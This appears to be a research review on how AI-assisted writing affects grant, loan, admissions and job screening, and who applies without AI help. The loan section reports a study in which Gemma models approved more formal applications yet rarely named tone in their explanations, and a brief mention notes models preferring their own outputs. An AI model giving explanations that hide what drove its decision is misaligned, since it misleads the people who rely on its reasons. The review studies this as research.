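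These results come from human review, so they don't show how an AI screener would treat the same proposals. NIH prohibits generative AI in peer review, as Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) note in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*.

The NIH result is also only a correlation. Scientists may use AI more for safe, well-planned projects and write the riskier ones themselves. Some may have become stronger applicants during the same years they took up AI. And because the study compares each scientist's applications with their own other applications, it can't show how someone who never uses AI fares against a colleague who always does. That comparison matters most for judging whether unassisted applicants are penalized.

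Still, there is no sign that NIH reviewers penalized AI writing overall, as the public policy program's admissions officers seem to have done. This may be because grant reviewers look for a feasible plan and care less about the applicant's own voice.

### Closer to what the agency funded before

Proposals with more AI involvement were also less distinctive. Qian's team used software that converts each abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for abstracts about similar research. They then measured each abstract's average distance from all the abstracts that the same agency had funded the year before:

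distance(*i*) = average over *j* of [1 − cos(*v*(*i*), *v*(*j*))]

Here *v*(*i*) is the vector for the new abstract and *v*(*j*) is the vector for a funded one. The researchers ranked these distances within each year. Among funded projects by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement ranked about five percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement at NSF, and about four points lower at NIH. The unpublished proposals showed the same pattern.

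Proposals with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work, apparently because the projects themselves were more similar to it rather than because language models make everyone sound alike. Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, which changed the wording substantially but kept the science the same. Their average distance from recently funded work barely changed, which suggests that the measure reflects what a project is about. The proposals with more AI involvement were also no further from their investigators' earlier ones, so the investigators hadn't moved away from their usual subjects.

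Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reported that AI use had made ideas less original. The study doesn't establish this, because scientists may use AI on projects that were already more conventional.

If NIH reviewers were rewarding familiar projects, a scientist who proposed the same project without AI would have been at no disadvantage. But familiarity alone can't explain the NIH advantage, because NSF proposals with more AI involvement also resembled funded work and had no detectable advantage. Qian's team suggest that NIH may reward incremental, feasible projects more than NSF does, though they call this speculative.

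Abstracts with more AI involvement scored as harder to read on a standard formula, so clearer writing isn't an obvious explanation either. However, that formula is based only on word and sentence length.

### What funders tell applicants

NIH said in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicants' original work. NSF holds investigators responsible for the accuracy and originality of their proposals and encourages them to disclose any use of generative AI. NIH's wording appears to allow some AI help but doesn't specify how much rewriting makes a proposal "substantially developed" by AI. Scientists probably submitted most of the proposals in Qian's study before NIH issued this rule, so the four-point advantage may not reflect how reviewers treat AI writing now.

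AI vocabulary is still common in the abstracts of funded projects. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in Britain. By 2026 the rate had fallen from its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH.

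The fall may have happened because newer models overuse different words, not because scientists are using AI less. Naser looked only at funded work, so the counts can't show whether AI-assisted proposals succeed more often.

### Funders that use AI for triage

Funders are under pressure to read faster. Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). One response is triage, which means removing the weakest proposals before full review.

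The best-documented system belongs to the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research. It uses three BERT-type language models, which are older and smaller than chatbots and classify text instead of writing it. The foundation trained them on the full text of past proposals and their reviewers' scores. The system flags a proposal only if all three models place it in the lowest of three classes. Two experienced reviewers then look at each flagged proposal, and it goes on to full review if either has a reasonable doubt.

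The foundation ran the system silently alongside its normal review in 2022 and used it in the actual review in 2023. The table shows what happened to the proposals in each round.

| | 2022 trial | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 |
| Rescued by a reviewer | 30 | 35 |
| Removed | 86 (hypothetically) | 63 |

In the trial, the normal process funded one of the 86 proposals that the system would have removed. That proposal's description was very different from those that usually succeed. Nobody can make the same check for 2023, because the 63 removed proposals never received a full review.

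Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who include foundation staff, warned the human checkers that the models may flag good proposals only because they are unusual. If AI-assisted proposals tend to resemble earlier successful ones, as Qian's results suggest, this kind of triage could favor them even if it ignored polish.

It may still reward polish, though. The models learned from past reviewers' scores, so if those reviewers preferred fluent English, the models could have learned the same preference. The foundation checked its past reviews for biases, such as gender and geographic bias, and found no evidence of systematic bias. But it doesn't report testing whether the models score AI-written proposals differently from unassisted ones.

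Other funders have given AI a larger role with fewer safeguards. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a research network, had used AI to reject half of the proposals for cybersecurity funding before anyone read them. After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). The reassessment could show how many good proposals the AI rejected, but to detect a penalty for unassisted writing, CRANE would also need to know which applicants had used AI to write their proposals.

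UKRI is moving more cautiously. It announced in September 2026 that it would test triage by its own staff and compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people had made. It also plans to use in-person checks, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards.

AI triage still seems to be rare. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, describe "la Caixa" as apparently the first to use it. Of the five case studies in *Funding by algorithm*, a handbook for research funders, only the one on "la Caixa" is about scoring proposals before review.

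### How well AI triage works

Most evaluations test whether a model agrees with expert reviewers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times. The average of those scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average score, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Given two proposals, the model would pick the reviewers' preferred one about 57% to 61% of the time.

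Reviewers also agree only weakly with one another. The correlation between two individual reviewers averaged 0.24, against 0.19 between the model and one reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues therefore think that such scores might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer at the first stage. They also warn that applicants may start writing for AI instead of for experts. The models saw only two sections of each application, which probably lowered the agreement. But with agreement this weak, much of the model's ranking must depend on something other than the quality that experts see, and the study didn't test whether polish was part of it.

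An Indian test found a more serious problem. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic screens with the decisions of a committee that had passed 323 of 959 proposals to the next round of a national program. A language model that judged whether each proposal's objectives fitted the program would have excluded 175 of the 323, compared with only 68 for a simple keyword method.

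Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that excluding a good proposal is a worse error than letting a weak one through, because later reviewers can reject the weak one but never see the excluded one. But the keyword method isn't necessarily fairer to people without AI. Fluent prose doesn't affect its results, but an applicant could ask a chatbot to add the program's preferred terms.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds work on social problems, got better results. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how AI agents analyzed each letter of interest and another agent ranked the letters by comparing over a thousand pairs. In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI identified the projects that the organization eventually funded about as well as its generalist reviewers had. The AI process cost roughly $200 per round, compared with $3,000 for the usual one.

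The AI shortlisted somewhat different projects, and Stanford Impact Labs says it can't yet tell whether this reflects bias or better judgment. People still review every proposal. The method of comparing proposals in pairs deserves particular scrutiny because Pombal's team found the most self-preference in that format.

None of these evaluations reports testing a model on both AI-written and unassisted versions of the same proposal. They show that AI triage can screen out good applications, but not that it does so more often to people who write without AI.

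Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, argue that AI writing separates a proposal's form from its scientific substance, and suggest alternatives such as funding lotteries. If a funder drew lots among all proposals that passed a basic check, extra polish would not help a proposal that had passed. Some reviewers at "la Caixa" proposed a similar lottery, but the foundation decided against it for now, partly because about 30% of the proposals reaching full review were still immature.

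### Loans decided on financial data

Many lending decisions rest on structured data, such as income and existing debts, which leave polish little room to affect the result.

The way a lender presents data to a language model can affect the model's decisions. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several text formats. One format listed facts as "age is 32, sex is female", while another put them in an ordinary sentence. The format changed both the accuracy of the decisions and the gaps between men and women. More natural sentences did not consistently help, and most of the models did worse than logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

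The lender chooses the format and can use the same one for everybody, so a better writing tool gives an applicant no advantage there. The experiment is a reason to test how a lender's system handles data, but it isn't evidence that the system penalizes unassisted writing.

### Loans decided partly on text

Writing matters more when lenders read descriptions of a business or a borrower's plans. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written and AI-refined text in lending, but the text came from loan officers, not borrowers. The study used officers' assessments of borrowers from 2,460 loans that a Chinese bank had made to small businesses in 2008 and 2009. The researchers had ChatGPT analyze and refine these assessments, then trained models to predict default from the financial data together with either version.

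The models usually predicted default better from ChatGPT's version of the bank's notes, partly because ChatGPT had added its own analysis of the borrower's risk of falling behind. Only 60 borrowers defaulted, which makes differences in accuracy hard to measure. The study covers only loans that the bank had approved, and it measures predictions of default, not anyone's chance of getting a loan. It suggests that AI can help a bank use its own notes, but it does not show that borrowers benefit from writing with AI.

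Borrowers on peer-to-peer lending sites, where individuals lend to strangers, often describe themselves and their plans. Wu and colleagues review earlier research in which claims to be "trustworthy" or "successful" influenced lenders' decisions. Another study used the percentage of misspelled words, among other features, to predict default. If a lender's model counts spelling mistakes against borrowers, someone who has a chatbot correct them could look safer than one with identical finances who doesn't. But this research mostly predates chatbots and doesn't compare people who use them with people who don't.

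The most direct evidence on style comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for features of an application that change a model's decision but that the model rarely gives as a reason. For each of up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a language model wrote two versions differing in one feature, and seven models were asked to approve or reject both.

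Two models favored a formal tone. Gemma 3 12B approved formal versions of applications 3.3 percentage points more often than less formal ones, and Gemma 3 27B did so 4.4 points more often. Both also favored applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 3.5 and 4.8 points respectively, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 2.1 points. Such a preference could also matter under credit discrimination law.

A chatbot can easily make an application more formal. But a language model produced both versions, so the experiment doesn't compare AI-written text with a borrower's own words. Arcuschin and colleagues checked the pairs for unintended differences but acknowledge that some may remain. For the other five models, the published results don't distinguish models where tone had no significant effect from models where the researchers never tested it. The applications were also synthetic, and none of the models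 was a bank's working system.

When tone changed the two Gemma models' decisions, their explanations rarely mentioned it. A loan officer who read only the explanation would probably see an argument about the applicant's finances and have no reason to suspect that the wording had affected the decision.

Polished writing can probably make the most difference in hardship letters, in which borrowers explain missed payments and ask for easier terms, because the lender needs to know what went wrong and whether it is likely to last. There seems to be no published research on how AI screeners judge these letters, or on whether borrowers who write them without AI are less likely to get help.

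## Who applies without AI help, and who has only weak tools

Poorer American adults are less likely to use chatbots, but price probably explains little of the gap, because free chatbots can rewrite a letter and few people at any income pay for a subscription. In the best data on college admissions, low-income applicants used AI at least as much as everyone else. People who worry that AI screening penalizes the poor usually assume instead that poorer applicants go without AI help.

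Applicants might write without AI because a good tool costs too much, they lack a suitable device or internet connection, they don't know how to use a chatbot, they don't want to use AI, or they don't want to break a rule against it. Cheaper subscriptions would help only those who can't afford a good tool.

### Which adults use chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half (49%) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

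| Group | Share who use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |

For a household of three, "lower income" means less than about $51,900 a year and "upper income" more than about $155,600. Age makes a bigger difference to chatbot use than income does. Most people aged 50 to 64 don't use a chatbot, and although many people over 65 aren't applying for anything, plenty of people in their fifties are looking for work. These figures cover any use, so the share who would use a chatbot to write an application is probably lower.

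Income also affects which chatbot people use. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 5,000 adults in March and April 2026. People in households earning under $50,000 make up 24% of US adults, but only 17% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 6% of Claude's. They make up 32% of the weekly users of Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and WhatsApp.

Using a tool that is popular with richer people isn't necessarily an advantage. In the cover-letter experiment by Pagan and colleagues, screeners that saw only the letter rated Claude Haiku 4.5's letters slightly below average. Pagan's team didn't test Meta AI, so it is unclear how that tool's users would fare.

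There is less evidence on education, disability and first language. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 57% of adults had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Pew recorded that 6% of adults were unable to work because of a disability, but it didn't report how many of them use chatbots. This gap matters because someone with dyslexia, for example, might benefit more than most people from help with writing.

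The closest evidence on first language suggests that people writing in a second language do use AI help. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that international applicants were much more likely than domestic ones to submit AI-written essays. The gap between applicants who submitted English test scores and those who didn't was smaller, so language probably isn't the whole explanation.

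### What a subscription buys

Few Americans pay for AI themselves. Consumer Edge, which analyzes card spending, found that in each income group below $150,000, between 2.4% and 3.7% of US cardholders paid for an AI service in early 2026. Above $150,000, about 5% did. The gap between the richest and poorest groups nearly doubled in a year, from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but it is still far smaller than the 25-point gap in chatbot use.

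Banks' figures are similar. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) cites Bank of America data in which about 3% of households were paying for AI in February, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC Bank estimate of about 2%.

A paid plan mostly buys more use of the better models. Michigan Public reports that, as of June 2026, free users could send ChatGPT's default model 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and allowed up to 1,280 messages a day. Crypto.news reports that Claude Pro and Google AI Pro cost about the same.

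Suppose an applicant needs three messages to rewrite a one-page letter. The first contains the letter, the job advertisement and an instruction not to add facts, and the other two ask for corrections. Someone on the free plan could finish three letters every five hours with the default model, and a subscriber could finish more than 400 a day. Three letters every five hours is enough for most people who are tailoring applications carefully.

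An applicant who runs out of messages can continue with the weaker model. It may write an equally successful letter, since lightweight hosted models did well in Pagan's experiment. Small local models ranked last there, but someone short of money is unlikely to use one, because running it takes a fairly good computer and some technical skill.

Paying could matter more if AI starts to submit applications as well as write them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expects that OpenAI will probably always offer a free version of it, but he didn't promise a free version of its eventual successor, which will probably be an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). If agents that could find vacancies and apply for them were available only to subscribers, subscribers could apply for many more jobs, even if their letters were no better.

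The card data also leave out subscriptions that employers pay for. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and some of them have paid accounts. Employers often limit personal use of these accounts, and laid-off workers lose access just as they start applying for jobs.

### Low-income applicants to one engineering school

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee and colleagues analyzed 81,663 applications to a highly selective US engineering school from the 2019–20 to 2023–24 admissions cycles. Each included a Common Application essay of 250 to 650 words. The researchers counted applicants as low-income if they received a fee waiver for documented financial need.

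The school didn't know who had used AI, so Lee's team estimated it from the wording, using a method similar to the one Qian's team applied to grant abstracts. They had GPT-4o write essays on the same questions and compared its vocabulary with that of essays from before ChatGPT. They then treated each new essay as a blend of the two:

*P*(*w*) = (1 − α)·*H*(*w*) + α·*M*(*w*)

Here *H*(*w*) is how likely the word *w* is in a human-written essay, *M*(*w*) is how likely it is in one by GPT-4o, and α is the AI share of the blend that best fits the essay. An α of 0.10 could mean that the applicant had AI write a short passage or lightly edit the whole essay, or that the applicant naturally writes a little like GPT-4o. The average α was 0.03 to 0.05 before ChatGPT could have influenced the essays, so small values are weak evidence that someone used AI.

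In the 2023–24 cycle, the average α rose to 0.102 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0.080 for the others. About 40% of each group had an α of zero, but 22.7% of applicants with a waiver had an α above 0.13, compared with 18.7% of the others. Low-income applicants to this school were therefore no more likely to go without AI, and a larger share of them seem to have relied on it heavily.

They also had worse results when they did. Lee's team fitted a regression to the 17,654 applications from that cycle, counting applicants as successful if the school admitted them, admitted them conditionally or put them on the waiting list:

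log(odds of success) = β·α + γ·*F* + δ·(*F* × α) + other factors

*F* is 1 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0 for the rest. The other factors include grades, test scores, sex, type of school, leadership and honors, and whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend college. The estimate of β was −0.92, so higher estimated AI use went with lower odds of success in both groups. The estimate of δ was −1.03, so the association was about twice as strong for applicants with a waiver. At an estimated AI use (α) of 0.13, the odds of success were about 11% lower for applicants without a waiver and 22% lower for those with one.

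In percentage points, however, the two groups would lose similar amounts, a little over two points each. In that cycle, 26.3% of applicants without a waiver succeeded, compared with 12.3% of those with one. From those averages, an α of 0.13 would reduce the two groups' chances to about 24.0% and 9.8%. The low-income applicants would therefore lose a much larger share of their original chance.

### Why this doesn't prove a penalty for being poor

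Lee and colleagues don't claim that AI use caused the lower success rates. Their regression leaves out much of what readers consider, such as recommendation letters and the strength of the essay's story. In the public policy program, a much fuller adjustment removed most of the raw gap between AI users and others. A similar adjustment might shrink the association at the engineering school too. It could also change the difference between the two income groups, for example if low-income students who relied heavily on AI also had the least time to prepare the rest of the application.

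The timing doesn't fit an AI explanation well either. The gap in success rates between the two groups grew from 10.7 percentage points before the 2023–24 cycle to 14.0 points during it, which Lee and colleagues suggest AI use may help explain. But their year-by-year analysis, in the appendix, shows that low-income applicants' relative chances fell between the 2022 and 2023 cycles, before estimated AI use rose. When it rose between the 2023 and 2024 cycles, the difference between the groups hardly changed after adjusting for grades and other factors. The researchers think the earlier fall may reflect the end of pandemic policies that made test scores optional.

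The applicants' wording doesn't explain much of the difference either. When Lee's team added 11 measures of length, vocabulary and complexity to the regression, the extra penalty for low-income applicants shrank by only 7.1%. Suspicious readers or less skillful use of AI could account for the remaining penalty, but the data can't separate these explanations from differences the researchers didn't measure.

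### A survey with the opposite result

A survey by foundry10, an education research organization in Seattle, suggests that low-income students used AI less for help with their college essays. Jennifer Rubin, who led the survey, described the results in College Essay Guy's podcast episode *Navigating College Applications with AI (Part 1)*. Overall, 30% of students had used AI for this purpose. The share was about 22% among students from families earning $50,000 or less and 40% among those from families earning $75,000 to $100,000.

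Rubin added that some of the other income groups showed no significant difference, so AI use may not have risen steadily with income. The sample was also fairly small. In February and March 2024, foundry10 surveyed 523 applicants aged 16 to 18, according to *Who Uses ChatGPT for College Essays?* (Thacker, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells essay reviews. If the two income groups 18 points apart had about 100 students each, the margin of error for that gap would be about 13 points.

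The survey and Lee's study both cover students who applied in 2023–24, so timing can't explain their conflicting results, but they measured different things. The survey counted any help from AI. *1 in 3 College Applicants Used AI for Essay Help* (Klein, 2024) reports that about half of the students who used AI did so to brainstorm topics or polish their spelling and grammar, and only about 6% of all students had it write their final drafts. An essay that began with a chatbot's list of topics might contain none of the chatbot's wording, so Lee's method would miss it. Both results could be right if better-off students mostly brainstormed with AI while poorer students more often drafted with it.

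Some students may also have hidden their AI use when answering the survey, and those whose teachers had called it cheating had more reason to. Low-income applicants to a selective engineering school probably know more about technology than most low-income students.

Neither study is a good guide to applicants in late 2026. College Board's *High School Student Use of AI Is Surging* reported that 84% of US high school students were using generative AI for schoolwork by the end of the 2024–25 school year. Rubin suggested that low-income students might not know these tools existed, which is much less likely now. Students may still differ in how often and how well they use them, since College Board also found that higher-achieving students were more likely to report frequent use.

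### Reasons other than price

Pew asked adults who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Sixty percent said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, 29% not knowing how to use a chatbot, and 3% being judged by others. The list didn't include cost or lack of a device, so the survey can't rule them out. But someone who has no interest in a free chatbot is unlikely to want a subscription.

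Not knowing about chatbots is more closely related to income. Among lower-income adults, 20% had heard nothing at all about them, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. A job center or library could help people who don't know about chatbots more by showing them a free one than by paying for a better one.

Skill also varies among people who use AI. Lee and colleagues cite research suggesting that better-off students prompt more skillfully and gain more from AI help with their writing. At the engineering school, among essays with signs of AI use, those from applicants with fee waivers were about 3% shorter and contained 4% fewer distinct words than those from other applicants. This is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because the two groups' essays also differed before ChatGPT.

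There is almost no direct evidence on devices and connections. Thacker suggests that some students lack a usable computer and a stable connection, but gives no data. Complete lack of access is probably rare among online applicants, since they all have some internet access and a phone is enough to have a chatbot rewrite a page. Someone working on a small screen or a shared library computer would still find it harder to check the rewrite for invented facts and ask for another version.

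Some applicants avoid AI because of rules. In Carnegie's 2025 survey, *AI Use in the College Search*, more than three-quarters of students said their school or a teacher had a policy on AI, though some of these policies presumably allow it. Rubin told the podcast that public school teachers seemed more hesitant about AI than private school teachers, which could lead poorer students to avoid it more often. Her evidence was anecdotal, from focus groups and teachers who work with foundry10.

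Colleges' rules also conflict. In 2024, according to Klein, Brown barred applicants from using AI at all, while Georgia Tech encouraged applicants who used AI to do so for brainstorming, editing and refining their ideas. Brown has since allowed AI for spelling and grammar. A cautious student applying to several colleges might follow the strictest rule on every application.

Some applicants who write without AI get help from other people. Nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a private admissions consultant. One student Klein interviewed used AI only to brainstorm, and her father edited all of her more than 70 essays. Applicants who have neither AI nor a person to help them are probably at the greatest disadvantage.

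### Who probably goes without in late 2026

Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much income matters. Among lower-income adults, 59% don't use a chatbot, compared with 34% of upper-income adults, who could easily afford one. Income could therefore account for about 25 of the 59 points, or less than half, and those 25 points also include differences in awareness, age and type of work. Inability to pay probably explains only a small share of them, since people can use most of these chatbots for free.

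Epoch AI's survey supports this. The Decoder reports that 44% of the high earners surveyed didn't use AI. The survey asked about the past week, so some of them may use AI occasionally.

The people most likely to apply without AI help are older job seekers, people who have never learned to use a chatbot, and people who refuse to use one or are following a rule against it. Lower-income adults are overrepresented among those who know nothing about chatbots, but low income alone no longer reliably predicts that a young college applicant will go without AI help. Some applicants with disabilities may also go without it, though there are no good figures on how many.

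Probably fewer people are limited to a weak tool than apply without AI help. They include applicants who use up a free allowance and those who run a small model on their own computer, perhaps to keep their personal information private. A subscription would help the first group, and lessons would help people who don't know how to use a chatbot, but neither would help someone who has decided to write without AI.

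## Does polished writing say anything true about the applicant?

A penalty on people who write without AI would be easier to defend if good writing showed who could do the job. Before ChatGPT, applications tailored to a particular job predicted good work on one large freelance site, but they no longer do. Correcting grammar and tone seems to help employers see what an applicant can offer, but there is little evidence that grammar and tone predict performance by themselves.

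### Why a costly letter can be informative

Signaling theory goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), and economists have mostly applied it to education. An employer can't see ability directly, but it can see whether an applicant has done something that takes time, effort or money, such as earning a degree or writing a careful letter. That step is informative only if it demands less of able people. If it demanded the same of everyone, able and less able applicants would make the same choice.

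Suppose half the applicants for a job are able, and the employer can't tell which half. A good letter takes an able applicant one hour and anyone else five. It raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by five percentage points, and each applicant would give 60 hours of effort to have the job. A good letter is therefore worth three hours of work (5% of 60). Able applicants write one and the others don't bother, because

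cost to able applicants (1 hour) < value of the letter (3 hours) < cost to others (5 hours)

An employer who receives a good letter can then be sure that an able person wrote it, even if the letter contains no useful facts and the job involves no writing.

Now suppose AI cuts the two writing times to 5 minutes and 25 minutes. Able applicants are still five times as fast, but both groups need far less than three hours, so everyone with AI sends a good letter. If all applicants have AI, the employer is back to a fifty-fifty guess.

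If some applicants don't have AI, the letter can end up measuring access to software instead of ability. Employers who notice that AI makes good letters easier to write will give those letters less credit. Suppose a good letter is then worth only half an hour of work to an applicant. Everyone with AI will still send one, but an able applicant without AI, who needs a full hour, will not. A screener that marks down plain letters will then penalize people for not having AI, whether or not they are able.

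### What tailored applications used to reveal

Galdin and Silbert looked for Spence's pattern in 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Employers offered a fixed price of $30 to $250, and each applicant sent a short proposal and a bid. Galdin and Silbert split the data at ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood its goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone, which a worker could reuse in many applications. Tailoring counted double, and a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

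Galdin and Silbert then used employers' choices to estimate what a better score was worth. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. Between late March and July 2024, it was worth only $14.85. Employers cared less about differences between proposals, even though scores varied more than before.

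Even before ChatGPT, employers seem to have paid for tailoring but not for polish. They were apparently looking for evidence that the worker had read the job post. Their willingness to pay for the four reusable qualities combined was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the study only weakly supports a screener that rewards grammar and tone.

They had good reason to, because among 8,185 workers hired before ChatGPT, those who scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Much of this link reflected effort. Workers who spent longer reading the post and writing the proposal tended to score higher and do better on the job, although the average time spent was only about a minute and a half.

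In the 2024 data, the score no longer predicted five-star work. The time workers spent on a proposal still did, but employers can't see that time, and the score no longer reliably indicated it. When workers used the site's own AI tool, the proposals that took longer scored lower.

These results cover only people who got the job. Someone hired despite a generic proposal probably had other strengths, which would hide part of any real link between proposals and performance. Galdin and Silbert therefore think the true link before ChatGPT was probably stronger than they measured.

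### What the 19% figure means

In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, widespread AI use causes employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. Pagan and colleagues cite the paper as showing this effect, but the 19% does not come from a comparison of actual hires before and after ChatGPT.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing. Employers could still see bids, countries, reputations and when workers applied. They hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

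The table shows the simulated change in hiring rates for four groups. A worker's cost is roughly the lowest payment that would make the job worth doing.

| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Bottom fifth of ability | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most because they can't compete on price. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers are no worse off, since lower pay makes up for weaker hires.

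The simulation has two important limits. It removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still put some value on a tailored proposal. Its estimates of ability also rest mainly on the effort workers put into proposals, and on the assumption that abler people find this effort easier. That assumption is Spence's condition, so the simulation can show how much would change if the condition held, but can't test whether it does.

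*Signaling in the Age of AI* used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs to measure what happened on the same site when the AI writing tool arrived in April 2023. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and by more among employers with recent hiring experience. Employers relied more on reputation scores instead, and the link between those scores and callbacks strengthened by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though it covers only the first five months and its authors call this result preliminary.

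The link weakened even for letters written without the site's tool. Employers couldn't tell a letter tailored by hand from one the tool had produced, so applicants who tailored their own got less credit for it.

### When better writing reveals ability

Helping applicants write can also give employers better information. In June and July 2021, van Inwegen and colleagues ran an experiment with 480,948 people registering on a large online labor market. A random half got software suggestions for correcting the spelling, grammar and style of their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the site's approval.

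Within a month, about 3.3% of those with the software had found work on the site, compared with 3.1% of those without it, a relative increase of 8% (95% interval: 3% to 13%). The two groups applied for similar numbers of jobs and asked for similar pay, so the difference probably came from how employers responded to the writing. In the published version, van Inwegen and colleagues also report that those with the software earned 10% more per hour.

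Employers' private ratings averaged about 8.84 out of 10 for both the assisted and unassisted groups. If employers had been using good writing as a sign of ability, they should have rated the assisted group lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing mainly made it easier to see who was suitable.

However, the ratings are a fairly weak test of this. Only about one in 14 hires in the assisted group happened because of the software. If those extra workers had been rated a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, about the size of the standard error. Given these results, the extra hires are unlikely to have been terrible, but they could have been somewhat disappointing.

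Employers also had little reason to change how they read résumés, because only some new arrivals had the software and it made only small corrections. The software improved spelling mostly among the weakest spellers. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if every applicant had a tool that writes the whole résumé.

### Why able people without help can still lose

If clear writing reveals ability, applicants who can't write clearly may be worse off when others get help. In Van Inwegen and colleagues' model, this can happen because able people can reveal their ability by writing a clear résumé, while less able people can't, since clear writing doesn't give them qualifications they lack.

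Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are able, and 20 of those 50 write clearly enough to show it. The other 80 applicants include 30 able people and 50 less able ones, so an employer who picks one of the 80 at random has a 38% chance of finding someone able. If software helps another 20 able people write clearly, only 10 able people remain among the other 60, and the chance falls to 17%.

The employer is right about the group as a whole but wrong about the ten able people in it who had no help. Good writing can therefore be informative on average even when penalizing its absence is unfair to particular people. Giving those ten people the software would help both them and the employer.

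This argument assumes that less able people can't produce a convincing résumé. That is plausible if they have only a spelling and grammar checker, but less so if they have a chatbot, which can read the job advertisement and supply the kind of language the employer is looking for.

### When AI writes the job posts

Employers send signals too, and AI can weaken them in the same way. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025; Emma Wiles is the same researcher as Emma van Inwegen) reports a mid-2023 experiment that offered AI-written first drafts of job posts to a random group of employers new to an online labor market. Only employers got the tool, so the experiment does not show what happens when both sides have AI.

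The offer raised an employer's chance of posting a job by 19% and cut writing time by 44%, but the number of matches didn't rise. Many of the extra posts came from employers who weren't very interested in hiring, and jobseekers wasted time applying to them. Wiles and Horton estimate that the resulting losses were six times the value of the time employers saved.

According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, a long, detailed job post used to suggest that an employer was serious, because it took time to write. AI drafts were all roughly the same length, and the posts that employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants. Posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire.

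The drafts were also more generic. In one example from *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, an employer wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI turned this into a longer post that also listed attention to detail and time management skills. These additions made the post look more complete but gave applicants little information about the work.

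Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that sites could charge employers ten cents or a dollar for each AI draft, which might deter those who don't intend to hire. A similar fee for applicants would be harder to justify. It would cost able and less able applicants the same, so it would not meet Spence's condition, and it would be hardest on the poorest.

### How the findings fit together

Much of the difference comes from how much of the writing people left to the software. *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, Wiles's thesis, contrasts résumés that AI improved but did not entirely write with job posts that AI drafted in full. The résumés led to more hiring with no sign of worse matches, while the posts became more generic and less likely to lead to a hire.

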